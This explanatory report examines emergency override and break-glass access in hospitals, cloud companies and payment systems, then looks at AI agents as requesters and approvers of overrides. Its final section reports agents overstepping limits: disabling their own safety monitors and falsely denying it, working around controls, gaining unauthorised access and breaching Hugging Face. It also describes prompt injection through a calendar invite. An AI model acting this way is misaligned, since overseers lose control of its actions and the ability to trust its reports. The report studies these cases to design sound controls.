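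Krebs on Security's *Tag Archives* summarizes a March 2022 report that criminals were taking over police and government email accounts and using them to obtain data from internet providers, phone companies and social media firms. The FBI noticed more advertisements for this on criminal forums in August 2024 and issued a warning that November. One seller claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. In some forged requests, criminals claimed that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company replied immediately.

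The warning gives no estimate of how many forged requests worked, and the advertisements are a poor guide because sellers have a reason to exaggerate. The advertisements do suggest that criminals see a market for hacked police accounts, and the FBI thought it likely that criminals were already using such accounts for forged requests.

The missing control is a check on who is asking. An email from a genuine police address proves only that the sender controls the account. If a company accepts emergency requests from thousands of police accounts, a criminal needs to take over only one, as with the staff logins at Sørlandet Hospital. Unlike the hospital, the company doesn't run these accounts, so it can't make them more secure. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the FBI was urging police departments and governments worldwide to protect their email better.

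PayPal refused one forged request in which the sender claimed to be investigating child trafficking and supplied a case number and a legal code for verification. Companies usually have no list of police case numbers to check against, so they can verify the number in a structured justification like this only by contacting the police force.

The FBI advises companies to look for altered signatures and logos, and for legal references that don't fit the country the request supposedly comes from. If they are still suspicious, they should contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. They need to contact the authority separately because a reply to a hacked account goes to the thief. Companies should probably do this for every emergency request, since a careful forgery won't look suspicious.

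A call takes time that a person in danger may not have. The company can shorten the delay by keeping a list of police duty desk phone numbers confirmed in advance. It can also limit the damage from a mistake by releasing only the data needed in the emergency, such as a phone's current location instead of its owner's whole account history.

### Borrowed votes and stolen credentials

In April 2022, a thief used an emergency voting rule to steal from the blockchain protocol Beanstalk. The thief briefly borrowed enough tokens to hold a large majority of the votes and used the rule to carry out a proposal about a day after submitting it, instead of after the usual voting period of about a week. The loss was immediately visible on the public ledger, but the shorter period had left other token holders little time to examine the proposal and object.

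There is little public evidence about stolen emergency credentials. Such thefts may be rare, or victims may not publish which account the thief used. Either way, the 1% yearly risk assumed for the payments company's emergency credential is a guess, and a company shouldn't lower it just because it hasn't heard of a case.

### Who could have checked?

When someone claimed an emergency, the abuse succeeded because nobody independent checked the claim at the time. Haga's emergency screen accepted a reason from the person who wanted to read the record. The telephone companies' employees relied on the FBI's word, and companies deceived by forged requests relied on an email. Beanstalk's rule required a large majority, but nobody outside that majority had to confirm that there was an emergency. The Haga employees whose ordinary permissions were too broad didn't have to claim an emergency.

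An independent check can be limited to whether the emergency is happening, so the person who does it doesn't have to understand the proposed action or have the authority to allow it. A nurse on the patient's ward could say whether a doctor from another department was treating the patient. The night desk at the payments company's bank could have confirmed that payments had stopped.

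## Why does emergency access widen after incidents, and what limits it?

Independent checks take time, so people often blame them when a repair is slow. Suppose an outage at the payments company lasts three hours, and according to the incident report, 50 minutes of that was spent waiting for a third approver. Managers can work out what the wait cost, but not how much the quorum saved by preventing theft, because nobody knows whether any would have occurred. The obvious recommendation is to give more people the emergency credential.

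The risk from widening access can stay hidden for years. Suppose two engineers hold a credential that each can use alone, and the company gives it to four more people after an outage each year. Each holder has a 1% yearly chance of having it stolen. By the fifth year, 18 people hold it, and the yearly risk of a theft has risen from 2% to about 17%. Yet there is a 60% chance that no theft happens in all five years. In that case, managers would see faster repairs and no harm, just as they would if the wider access were safe.

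People tend to fix the failure they have just seen, so after an outage prolonged by access controls, they usually widen emergency access. Incidents don't always have this effect. Citigroup tightened its limits after the 2022 trading mistake because the override had visibly caused the loss, and Facebook kept the access controls that had slowed its engineers during the 2021 outage.

Nobody has a similar reason to take the keys back afterwards. Citigroup's loosened price control, for example, went unreviewed for two years.

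### Forty requests in a shift

An emergency path can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it. If normal approval takes 15 minutes, an override takes one, and 40 requests arise in a shift, the override saves:

40 × (15 − 1) = 560 minutes, or 9 hours 20 minutes

That overstates the benefit, since a nurse can look after another patient while waiting. But even if only a quarter of each wait is wasted, the override saves nearly two hours a shift.

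Staff feel the benefit of overrides every day but may never notice the mistakes that get through. If one order in 200 contains a mistake that a pharmacist would catch, 40 overrides per shift let through an average of one mistake every five shifts, and many of those mistakes do no lasting harm.

### How far "normalisation of deviance" fits

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards. Her example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers had advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Managers overruled them and launched at 36°F.

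Vaughan found that NASA had followed its usual decision process, although she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had known about the problem with the seals and repeatedly tried to fix it. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. AHRQ PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, adds that knowledge was scattered among separate groups and that staff explained away unwelcome test results.

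This fits everyday overrides well. Each override that ends without harm makes the next seem safer, and the people involved may believe they are doing their jobs properly. They may also get less warning than NASA did. Its engineers could examine a returning shuttle for damage, but a nurse who skips a pharmacist's check and happens to have the right drug doesn't learn how close they came to a mistake.

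When a company gives more people emergency access after an outage, somebody proposes the change and somebody approves it, perhaps for good reasons. Normalisation explains that deliberate decision less well than it explains what may happen next, when the wider access becomes ordinary and nobody asks whether it is still necessary.

Knowing about the problem may not prevent it. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book came out, NASA lost a second shuttle and its crew, and investigators reported findings similar to those on Challenger.

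### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan. She had come in with a brain injury, but she was improving and staff were preparing to discharge her, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022). A doctor ordered the sedative Versed to calm her for the scan. RaDonda Vaught, an intensive care nurse helping wherever she was needed that day, went to get it from the drug cabinet.

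Vaught couldn't find Versed under the patient's name. According to prosecutors, as reported in KFF Health News' *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry*, she had typed "VE", not realising that she should have looked for the drug's generic name, midazolam. They said she then used the override, which opened a much larger selection of drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. According to the Tennessee Court of Appeals' *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* (2025), Vaught testified that she would have typed the whole name, but later accepted the nursing board's finding that she typed at least "VE".

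According to the prosecution's documents, Vaught overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings at the cabinet. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* describes how she turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions but never read the name on the front. She injected the drug and left Murphey unmonitored because another nurse had told her monitoring wasn't necessary. Murphey's heart stopped. Staff restarted it, but she died early the next morning.

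Vaught didn't need to skip the pharmacist's check. The cabinet's records show that a pharmacist had approved the order for Versed at 2:49 p.m., ten minutes before she took out the vecuronium, so the right drug should have been available through the normal path under its other name.

#### Twenty overrides in three days

Vaught told the nursing board that an overhaul of the hospital's electronic records system was causing constant problems and delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around them. Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. She testified that nurses needed an override even to get a patient a bag of fluids.

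Other people supported parts of this. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) reports in *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) that various nurses had used overrides to take out almost two dozen medicines for Murphey. Leanna Craft, a nurse educator in Vaught's unit, testified that overrides were common there at the time, according to Court TV's *former nurse guilty of homicide in medication error death* (2022).

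The hospital's written policy for high-risk drugs was much stricter. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a report by federal inspectors, quotes a rule that a pharmacist reviews orders before staff take drugs from a cabinet, unless delay would harm the patient. Few bags of fluid would have qualified for that exception. If Vaught's account is right, emergency access had widened considerably in practice without anyone rewriting the policy.

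Witnesses disagreed about whether the delays were still happening when Murphey died. Terry Bosen, the hospital's medication safety officer, testified that the hospital had technical problems in 2017 but had resolved them weeks before the death. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse whom the prosecution called, testified that all the hospital's nurses were having delays in late 2017. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports Gulley's testimony and notes that Vanderbilt never confirmed or denied widespread use of overrides.

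If Bosen was right, the habit continued after the fault that started it was fixed. That is easy to believe, since nurses who have used a shortcut for weeks may not stop when the software improves, especially if nobody tells them to.

#### The nurse or the hospital?

Prosecutors called the override reckless and based their reckless homicide charge partly on it. One said Vaught was worse than a drunk driver, as if she had been driving with her eyes closed. According to Advisory Board's *The 'technological vulnerability' that can lead to medical errors*, nurse consultant Donna Jones testified that Vaught fell below the expected standard of care by not reading the drug's name, missing the red warning label and leaving the patient.

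The strongest part of this case holds whether or not overrides were routine. Bosen had told the nursing board that the hospital expected anyone using an override to check the drug against the order, and Vaught admitted that she hadn't looked at the label.

In March 2022, the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that the judge gave her three years' probation and that the court would erase the conviction if she completed it. The nursing board had already revoked her licence, and an appeals court upheld the revocation in March 2025.

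ISMP replied that Vaught had made a human error and taken risks she didn't recognise, which is different from consciously ignoring a serious risk. Nurses at her hospital were allowed to use the override and did so every day, so she had little reason to think of it as dangerous. ISMP also listed faults in the hospital's systems:

- The cabinet offered a paralysing drug after someone typed two letters.
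- Staff couldn't search for brand names and generic names at the same time.
- The hospital didn't keep the drug in a sealed box or emergency kit.
- The radiology unit had no barcode scanner that might have caught the mistake.

An investigator testified that the state health department also believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", although it didn't penalise the hospital.

Vaught could have prevented the death by reading the label, and the hospital could have prevented it by keeping a paralysing drug out of reach of a nurse looking for a sedative. But convicting the nurse does not narrow the override. ISMP feared that it would also discourage nurses from reporting override mistakes that hurt nobody, and a hospital needs those reports to learn that its override covers too many drugs.

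Even a fatal error can go unreported. Vanderbilt didn't report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. Regulators learned about the error months later from an anonymous tip.

### Cloudflare gives more people access

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, deliberately widened its emergency access after two outages. On 18 November 2025, its network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, 28% of the applications that rely on it failed for about 25 minutes. Both times, the company had sent a faulty settings change to data centres around the world within seconds.

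Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the second outage, acknowledges that the repairs took too long. The company's security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, and circular dependencies had made some internal systems unavailable. Cloudflare's login page also relied on one of the company's own services to tell people from bots. When that service failed in November, many customers who weren't already signed in couldn't change their settings.

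Cloudflare promised to give staff faster access in an emergency while keeping its security requirements, and in spring 2026 it announced that it had finished the work. Previously, only a handful of people could use its emergency paths, which reached a limited set of tools. The company reviewed which tools engineers needed to find faults and change live systems, then built backup authorisation for 18 key services. More than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

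#### The case for the change

A handful of people may be too few to handle a worldwide outage. Some will be asleep or travelling, and those who answer may not know the service that has failed. If they can use only some of the tools, they may be able to see a fault but not fix it.

The change may also have added less risk than it appears. Many Cloudflare engineers presumably had permission to repair these services on ordinary days but lost it when the login system failed. A backup route that restores the same permissions gives those engineers no new powers, though it does give an attacker another way in. Having two hundred people practise together also makes mistakes with unfamiliar tools less likely.

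Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on numbers that outsiders don't have. Suppose the company went from five emergency users to 50, and each had a 0.1% yearly chance of having their credentials stolen. The chance of at least one theft would rise from 0.5% to 4.9% a year. If better access had halved both outages, it would have saved about 1.3 hours. The change would then be worthwhile in a year like 2025 if a theft did less damage than about 30 hours of outage, but a thief who could change live systems at a company this central to the internet might do much more.

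Cloudflare has also made such outages less likely. It now releases most settings changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear, and its systems fall back on earlier settings if they can't read new ones. This is probably the best part of its response, since it prevents outages without giving anyone more power. But it also means the wider access should save less time in future than it would have in 2025. The remaining argument for wider access is that the next outage may have a cause nobody has thought of.

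#### What the public account leaves out

Cloudflare doesn't say in these posts how many people can now use the emergency paths. The drill involved 200 people, but they may not all have access. Cloudflare also doesn't say whether the access expires, whether anyone limits or reviews its use, or who would have to approve a further extension. It may have good rules on all of this that it prefers not to publish, but customers can't tell from the posts whether it has kept its promise about security.

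The company has taken more visible steps to stop its engineering standards from slipping. It turned lessons from the outages into mandatory rules, and software checks new code against them. It could do something similar for emergency access by recording who has it and why, and flagging any addition.

### Keeping a wider path from becoming permanent

The case for expiry dates, usage caps and requiring a quorum to widen emergency access rests mainly on reasoning, because there is little published evidence on how well these limits work.

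With automatic expiry, the wider access ends unless somebody justifies keeping it and the approvers renew it. If the four people the payments company adds after each outage lose the credential a year later, no more than six people hold it at once, and the yearly risk stays at about 6% instead of reaching 17%.

Access with an end date can expire just before an emergency, as Balancer's power to pause some of its older pools did. The company should therefore set the end date only on the added people or powers and leave the original emergency path in place. It should also avoid end dates when few approvers are at work, and test the emergency path after each expiry.

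If widening emergency access required a full quorum, three of the five approvers would have to agree before anyone else could get the credential or it could be used on another system. The delay would rarely matter, because adding a permanent holder can almost always wait until morning. The rule would also stop someone who stole the emergency credential from using it to create more credentials, provided the software enforced the rule even on emergency users.

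A quorum is less useful against the pressure that follows an outage. All five approvers will have read the same incident report and may be eager to agree. The company could balance the report by requiring the proposal to include an estimate of the added risk, and by asking someone from the security team to argue against the proposal. Even then, the quorum wouldn't have helped at Vanderbilt, where nurses already had an override and seem to have used it far more often than the written policy was meant to allow.

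A cap on uses deals with that problem more directly, but a strict one could be dangerous. If the cabinet had blocked every override after the tenth, Murphey's nurses would have reached the limit about halfway through her care, perhaps when she needed something urgently. Nurses might also have saved overrides for later or borrowed a colleague's login. It would be safer for the tenth override to alert a pharmacist and a manager without blocking the next one. A cap also wouldn't prevent a fatal mistake on a single override.

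### Making the normal path easier

People have less reason to use an override if the normal path is nearly as quick. If approval took three minutes instead of 15, overriding all 40 requests would save 80 minutes instead of more than nine hours. Hospitals and companies can speed up approval by adding approvers or by approving low-risk requests automatically. They should not do it by having approvers glance at each request and click, because that would make the check worthless.

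The Vanderbilt case shows why approval time is too narrow a measure. The pharmacist approved the order only two minutes after it appeared in the cabinet's system, but Vaught used the override because her search failed. Being able to search for the drug under either of its names would have helped her more than faster approval.

Barrett and colleagues at Google treat the need for an override as a sign that the normal tools lack a safe way to do the task. They warn that overrides can otherwise become routine and stop feeling urgent. On this view, the nurses' repeated overrides for bags of fluid should have prompted the hospital to make fluids available through normal access. Moving each such task to the normal path also makes the remaining overrides easier to review.

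A task shouldn't be made part of routine access just because people often use an override for it. The team still has to work out which check people have been skipping, then either build a normal approval process that keeps the check or decide that it was unnecessary. Otherwise the override rate falls while the risk stays the same, as may happen in hospitals that simply give everyone wider access to records.

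### A 60-week trial in intensive care

One veterans' hospital tested three ways of reducing drug overrides in its surgical intensive care unit: teaching nurses one to one, introducing a list of drugs for override, and narrowing nurses' override rights at the cabinet. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* reports the results from January 2019 to February 2020, covering 1,783 overrides for 616 patients. The main measure was the override rate, chiefly for controlled drugs and antibiotics.

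| Measure | Effect on the main override rate | Effect on fentanyl infusions, the most common override |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one teaching | Significant fall (P < 0.0001) | Significant fall (P = 0.003) |
| Override list | No significant effect (P = 0.366) | No significant effect |
| Narrower override rights | No significant effect (P = 0.414) | Significant fall (P = 0.017) |

After the teaching, the override rate stayed lower for the rest of the study. The hospital began counting overrides for all drugs in the unit's cabinet in November 2019, and the monthly rate for these drugs fell from 7.63% to 2.90%.

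Teaching did surprisingly better than software restrictions, which don't rely on anyone's memory. Many nurses may not have known which overrides were proper, or how to get the drug another way. If the teaching came first, as the order of the results suggests, it may also have removed most of the avoidable overrides and left little for the other two measures to improve. A finding of "no significant effect" also doesn't rule out an effect, particularly in a study of a single unit.

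The study had no comparison unit, so something else may have caused part of the fall. It also counted overrides, not medication errors or patient harm. The results are still a good reason to explain the rules to staff in person before concluding that staff are ignoring them. The fentanyl result suggests narrower rights can help too, at least for a drug that nurses often take by override.

### Five letters instead of two

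Other safeguards are meant to make the override less dangerous when nurses do use it. ISMP wants cabinets to require at least the first five letters of a drug's name. Three would have been enough to separate Versed from vecuronium, but four are needed to separate Versed from verapamil, or the anaesthetic ketamine from the painkiller ketorolac. ISMP expects five letters to prevent nearly all such mix-ups, because few cabinets contain two drugs whose names begin with the same five.

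KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found seven more reports, made after Vaught's arrest in 2019, of staff typing three letters or fewer and then giving or nearly giving the wrong drug. The true number of such cases is probably much higher, since hospitals don't have to report most mix-ups.

The two main manufacturers were slow to make the safeguard standard. Omnicell added a five-letter search in 2020 but left it off by default. BD raised its default to three letters in 2019 and, as of spring 2022, planned to raise it to five later that year, though hospitals would still be able to turn it off.

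The rule also slows down people who want the right drug. Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals, found that staff misspelled "morphine" and lost time over tranexamic acid, a clotting drug that emergency rooms can need quickly. It put up spelling reminders and kept the rule. Michelle Lehner, a nurse near Atlanta, spent almost 20 minutes looking for the anti-inflammatory drug Solu-Medrol because she had left out the hyphen. She eventually took it from an old cart that the hospital kept for power cuts. Better software could remove much of this delay by ignoring hyphens and recognising common misspellings.

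Lehner thought hospitals should isolate the most dangerous drugs instead of making every search harder. This is probably the better remedy for vecuronium, a paralysing drug, although hospitals could do both. Doctors sometimes need a paralysing drug within seconds to put a breathing tube into a patient, so hospitals can't lock it away completely. But they can keep it in a sealed kit with the other equipment for that procedure, and a nurse looking for a sedative would have no reason to open the kit.

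## What changes when AI agents request or approve actions?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools without a person choosing each one. Some of the safeguards that hospitals and cloud operators use work as well on agents as on people, but others depend on fears and limits that agents may not have. For example, a nurse can use only so many overrides in a shift and knows that someone may ask about them later. An agent has no licence to lose and can make thousands of requests a day.

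What changes depends largely on the agent's role. At the payments company, an agent that maintains the live database might request an override at three in the morning. A different agent might be one of the five approvers. Or an agent might have failed, so the engineer on duty has to override it or do its work by hand.

### When the agent asks for the override

The safeguards that carry over most easily to AI agents are those that don't depend on who makes the request. Restricting emergency access to one database, or ending it after an hour, limits an agent as much as it limits an engineer. Logs still work, provided that the system writes them instead of relying on the agent to report what it did.

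Deterrence is much less reliable with AI agents. Checking afterwards works partly because people expect to be punished for misuse, and attendees at the 1999 workshop already doubted that this would apply to automated programs. A company can switch an agent off, retrain it or withdraw its permissions, but it has little reason to assume that the threat of this affects what the agent does. It can still hold responsible the person who set the agent to work, if the log records who that was. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes an access token that identifies both the person and the agent, permits one kind of action on one system, and expires after 5 to 60 minutes. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the idea doesn't depend on Okta's products.

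Agents also seem to misuse access for different reasons than people do. The Haga hospital's staff were curious, whereas the agents in recent incidents were mostly trying too hard to finish a task. OpenAI described two cases in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep safety monitoring, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

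OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

Anthropic found rare cases in which its Mythos 5.1 model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to complete the user's task. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, but if each response led to one action, a company whose agents took a million actions a day could have up to 100 such cases daily.

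An agent's typed reason is weak evidence that an override is justified. The agent may treat an action as authorized when nobody authorized it, and it can write a convincing justification in a second. An incident number is better evidence, but only if the agent can't open incidents itself.

#### Emergencies that exist only in a text

An agent can also be deceived by what it reads, because it may treat text in an email or a web page as instructions. Kolhe describes a demonstration from August 2025 in which researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant control lights, shutters and a boiler. The assistant needed permission to read the calendar, but calendar text should not have been able to make it operate a boiler.

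Someone could fake an emergency in the same way. Suppose the payments company's agent reads customers' complaints, and someone submits one claiming that all payments have stopped and staff should use the emergency path at once. A person might believe this too, as companies believed the forged police requests, but most engineers would check the payment figures first.

Before the emergency path opens, a separate program can check whether payments have really stopped, using measurements that neither the agent nor a customer can alter. The earlier cases lacked this independent check. It works equally well whether the agent is mistaken, deceived or misbehaving. The check doesn't show that the proposed repair is good, so the company still needs to limit what the emergency path can access.

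### A thousand overrides a day

Even honest requests are a problem if there are enough of them. Suppose the company has 1,000 agents, each taking 1,000 actions a day, and 0.1% of the actions go through the emergency path:

1,000 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 overrides a day

Reviewing 1,000 agent actions a day after the fact, at three minutes each, takes 50 hours, or more than six people working eight-hour shifts, weekends included. Requiring a quorum of three people to approve each action beforehand would take 150 hours a day. A request would arrive every 86 seconds on average, day and night, and the approvers would soon be clicking "approve" without reading.

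Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions. It then discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth case.

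After that, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At three minutes each, one person would have needed about 230 years of full-time work to review them. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but the reviewer was from the same family of models as the agents under review and might share some of their blind spots. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts only while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

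Adding automatic alarms helps only if someone acts on them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

One advantage with agents is that their overrides often have a common cause. If an expired certificate accounts for 900 of the day's 1,000 overrides, a reviewer can investigate the certificate once and have a program confirm that the 900 agents all took the same harmless step. Reviewing the other 100 then takes five hours. The program has to compare the actions, not just the stated reasons, because a misused override could have the same stated reason as the rest.

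A strict cap on emergency overrides makes more sense for agents than for nurses, because an agent that reaches its cap can usually stop and hand the task to a person. The cap should cover the whole group as well as each agent. If 1,000 copies of an agent misread the same instruction and each uses the override once, none exceeds an individual cap of ten.

### When an agent is one of the approvers

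Agents would be very convenient approvers because they are available at any time. However, it is difficult to ensure that they are independent, and the payments company's quorum was so strong because its approvers were independent.

Suppose the company replaces the five people with five copies of one model, and an attacker has a 2% chance of writing a harmful request that the model will approve. The copies read the same words, so if one approves a harmful request, the others probably will too. The risk is then close to 2%, about 250 times the 0.0078% that the company would calculate if it treated the copies as independent. The true risk may be somewhat lower because copies can give different answers to the same question, but using five copies instead of one adds little protection.

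An attacker can also keep submitting new versions of a refused request. If each version has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 64%. A human approver would be suspicious long before the fiftieth, but an AI approver with no memory of earlier requests wouldn't, so the approval system should count refusals and call a person after the first few.

AI approvers with different product names may be the same model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable to the public and Claude Mythos to vetted organisations, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Models from separate companies are a better choice, though one false statement in a request can still mislead them all. Giving them different evidence would help, such as live payment figures for one and the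 proposed change for another.

Approvers should also have no private channel to the agent making the request. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had built their own message board. Nothing suggests that they used it to obtain approvals, but an approver that works alongside the requester can lose its independence, as the telephone companies' employees did when they worked inside the FBI.

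#### Adding an agent to a human quorum

An agent approver is more useful when it is added to human approvers than when it replaces them. Suppose the company keeps its five engineers and adds an agent whose approval is always required. An attacker who has compromised enough engineers has a 2% chance of also getting the agent's approval. The table compares this with the case in which whatever deceives the engineers always deceives the agent.

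| Who must approve | Chance of a quorum on a bad night | Yearly risk if the agent is independent | Yearly risk if the agent adds no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 engineers | 68.3% | 0.0078% (no agent) | 0.0078% (no agent) |
| 3 of 5 engineers and the agent | 68.3% | 0.00016% | 0.0078% |
| 2 of 5 engineers and the agent | 91.3% | 0.0077% | 0.38% |

In the last row, an independent agent gives the company a quorum on far more nights at almost exactly the original risk. If the agent isn't independent, the risk is about 50 times higher, and the company may not find out until somebody attacks. Requiring the agent's approval in addition to that of three engineers can't raise the risk of misuse, but it gives the agent a veto, so a model that is down or wrongly rejects a request could block an urgent repair.

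A company can test an agent approver far more thoroughly than a human one, for example by sending it thousands of harmful requests overnight and measuring how many it approves. These tests are informative only if the agent behaves the same way when the requests are real. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's release of a model that, more often than other recent Claude models, voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

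Separation of duties, logs and random checks still apply to agent approvers, but social accountability does not. An engineer who signs a request knows that colleagues will remember the signature if the database is lost. It isn't safe to assume that an agent has a similar reason to be careful.

### When a person takes over from an agent

Nearly every safeguard on human use of the emergency path still works when a person overrides an agent, because that person has a name, a job and colleagues who can review the decision. Reviewers should treat a mistaken stop leniently, though, since staff who expect blame for halting a healthy agent may wait too long to halt a faulty one.

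A harder problem is that people may no longer be able to do the work when the agents fail. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* advises customers to write step-by-step manual instructions for each critical process in advance, including the credentials required, the people to call, how long the work should take, and when it is safe to return to the agents. AWS considers the most dangerous mistake to be storing these instructions in a system that depends on the failed agents, the same circular dependency as with the Google password manager.

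AWS also advises the company to decide in advance when operators should take over from the agents. Its examples are an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, or a complete loss of the agents for five minutes. Operators then don't have to debate under pressure whether a failure is serious enough to step in. But an agent that removes its own monitor may produce no errors, so a company needs other triggers for agents that appear to be working well.

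Staff should walk through the instructions every three months and carry them out in a test environment twice a year. AWS warns against plans that only one or two people know how to follow. Practice matters more as agents take over routine work, because fewer employees will have done that work recently.

It can't make up for volume, however. If 5% of the payments company's million daily agent actions are essential and each takes a person three minutes, the work would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 staff on eight-hour shifts. The company has to decide beforehand which work it will abandon during an outage, and it may need simpler software that doesn't use an AI model for the rest.

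Stopping an agent also does not undo its earlier actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and that there is no general way to resume a conversation the monitor has stopped. Someone has to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. Because the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

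### Keeping the emergency credential away from agents

A company could let agents hold emergency credentials and trust them to use the credentials properly. Models have improved quickly in tests of whether they use credentials they aren't supposed to. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for trying out software, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, November 2026).

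The environment was deliberately weakened, so the 3.1% rate isn't a forecast for ordinary work. But a company with 1,000 agents would need a rate much closer to zero before leaving a powerful credential within their reach.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* avoids the problem by never giving agents a credential they could reuse. A change goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact change, such as opening one port in a firewall.
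2. A separate system checks the proposal and issues a signed certificate for that change alone.
3. The broker, a program between the agents and the live systems, checks that the certificate is valid, unused and not revoked, and that conditions haven't changed since the check.
4. The broker creates a temporary credential limited to that change, carries the change out and records the result.

Only human operators can sign an emergency override, so an agent can't use that route even if it decides, or someone convinces it, that there is an emergency. In simulated attacks and faults, 1,000 of each kind, the prototype let no forbidden change through. It typically added 0.03 to 0.14 seconds to each change.

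The broker also gives operators a power that can only stop actions. They can revoke every outstanding certificate at once, and in the tests the broker was rejecting all of them within 5.2 seconds. A temporary AWS credential that the broker has already issued can last 15 minutes, but it works only for the approved task.

The design has two important weaknesses. The broker enforces the earlier system's approvals without checking whether they were sound, so a harmful change with a valid certificate goes ahead. And if the broker fails, all agent changes stop. In the paper's design, the broker also checks and carries out human overrides, so a company would need another route for emergencies when the broker is down.

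#### Letting the agent fail

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is meant to change what an agent attempts. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail the task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

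The Hugging Face incident supports the idea. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task and plenty of time. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, 198 of the test's 989 tasks had never been solved by any model before the breach. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. One lesson was that an AI should be allowed to give up.

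Milder versions of the same behaviour occur in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The cases Anthropic found had minimal real-world impact. A model that followed Microsoft's rule would have reported that it couldn't get the data.

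Unlike the broker, a written rule depends on the agent interpreting it correctly. OpenAI's agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring and wrongly concluded that their instructions allowed them to remove it. An agent that believes it has permission doesn't think it is working around a rule. Training could make such mistakes rarer, but the company still needs a barrier against the rest.

An agent can also do harm by giving up. If it stops while restoring a hospital's drug records, it should at least alert someone who can continue, so the rule works best alongside AWS's rehearsed takeover. The three designs cover different parts of the problem, so a company could reasonably use all of them.

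### The case for letting agents act alone

The best argument for giving an agent its own emergency power comes from cyber defence, where an attack may succeed while the defender waits for a person. Kolhe recounts that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, with the agent doing most of the work. A defender who needs 20 minutes to wake two approvers is at a disadvantage against an attacker that works without pause. As in blockchain finance, some attacks will be over before any group of people can respond.

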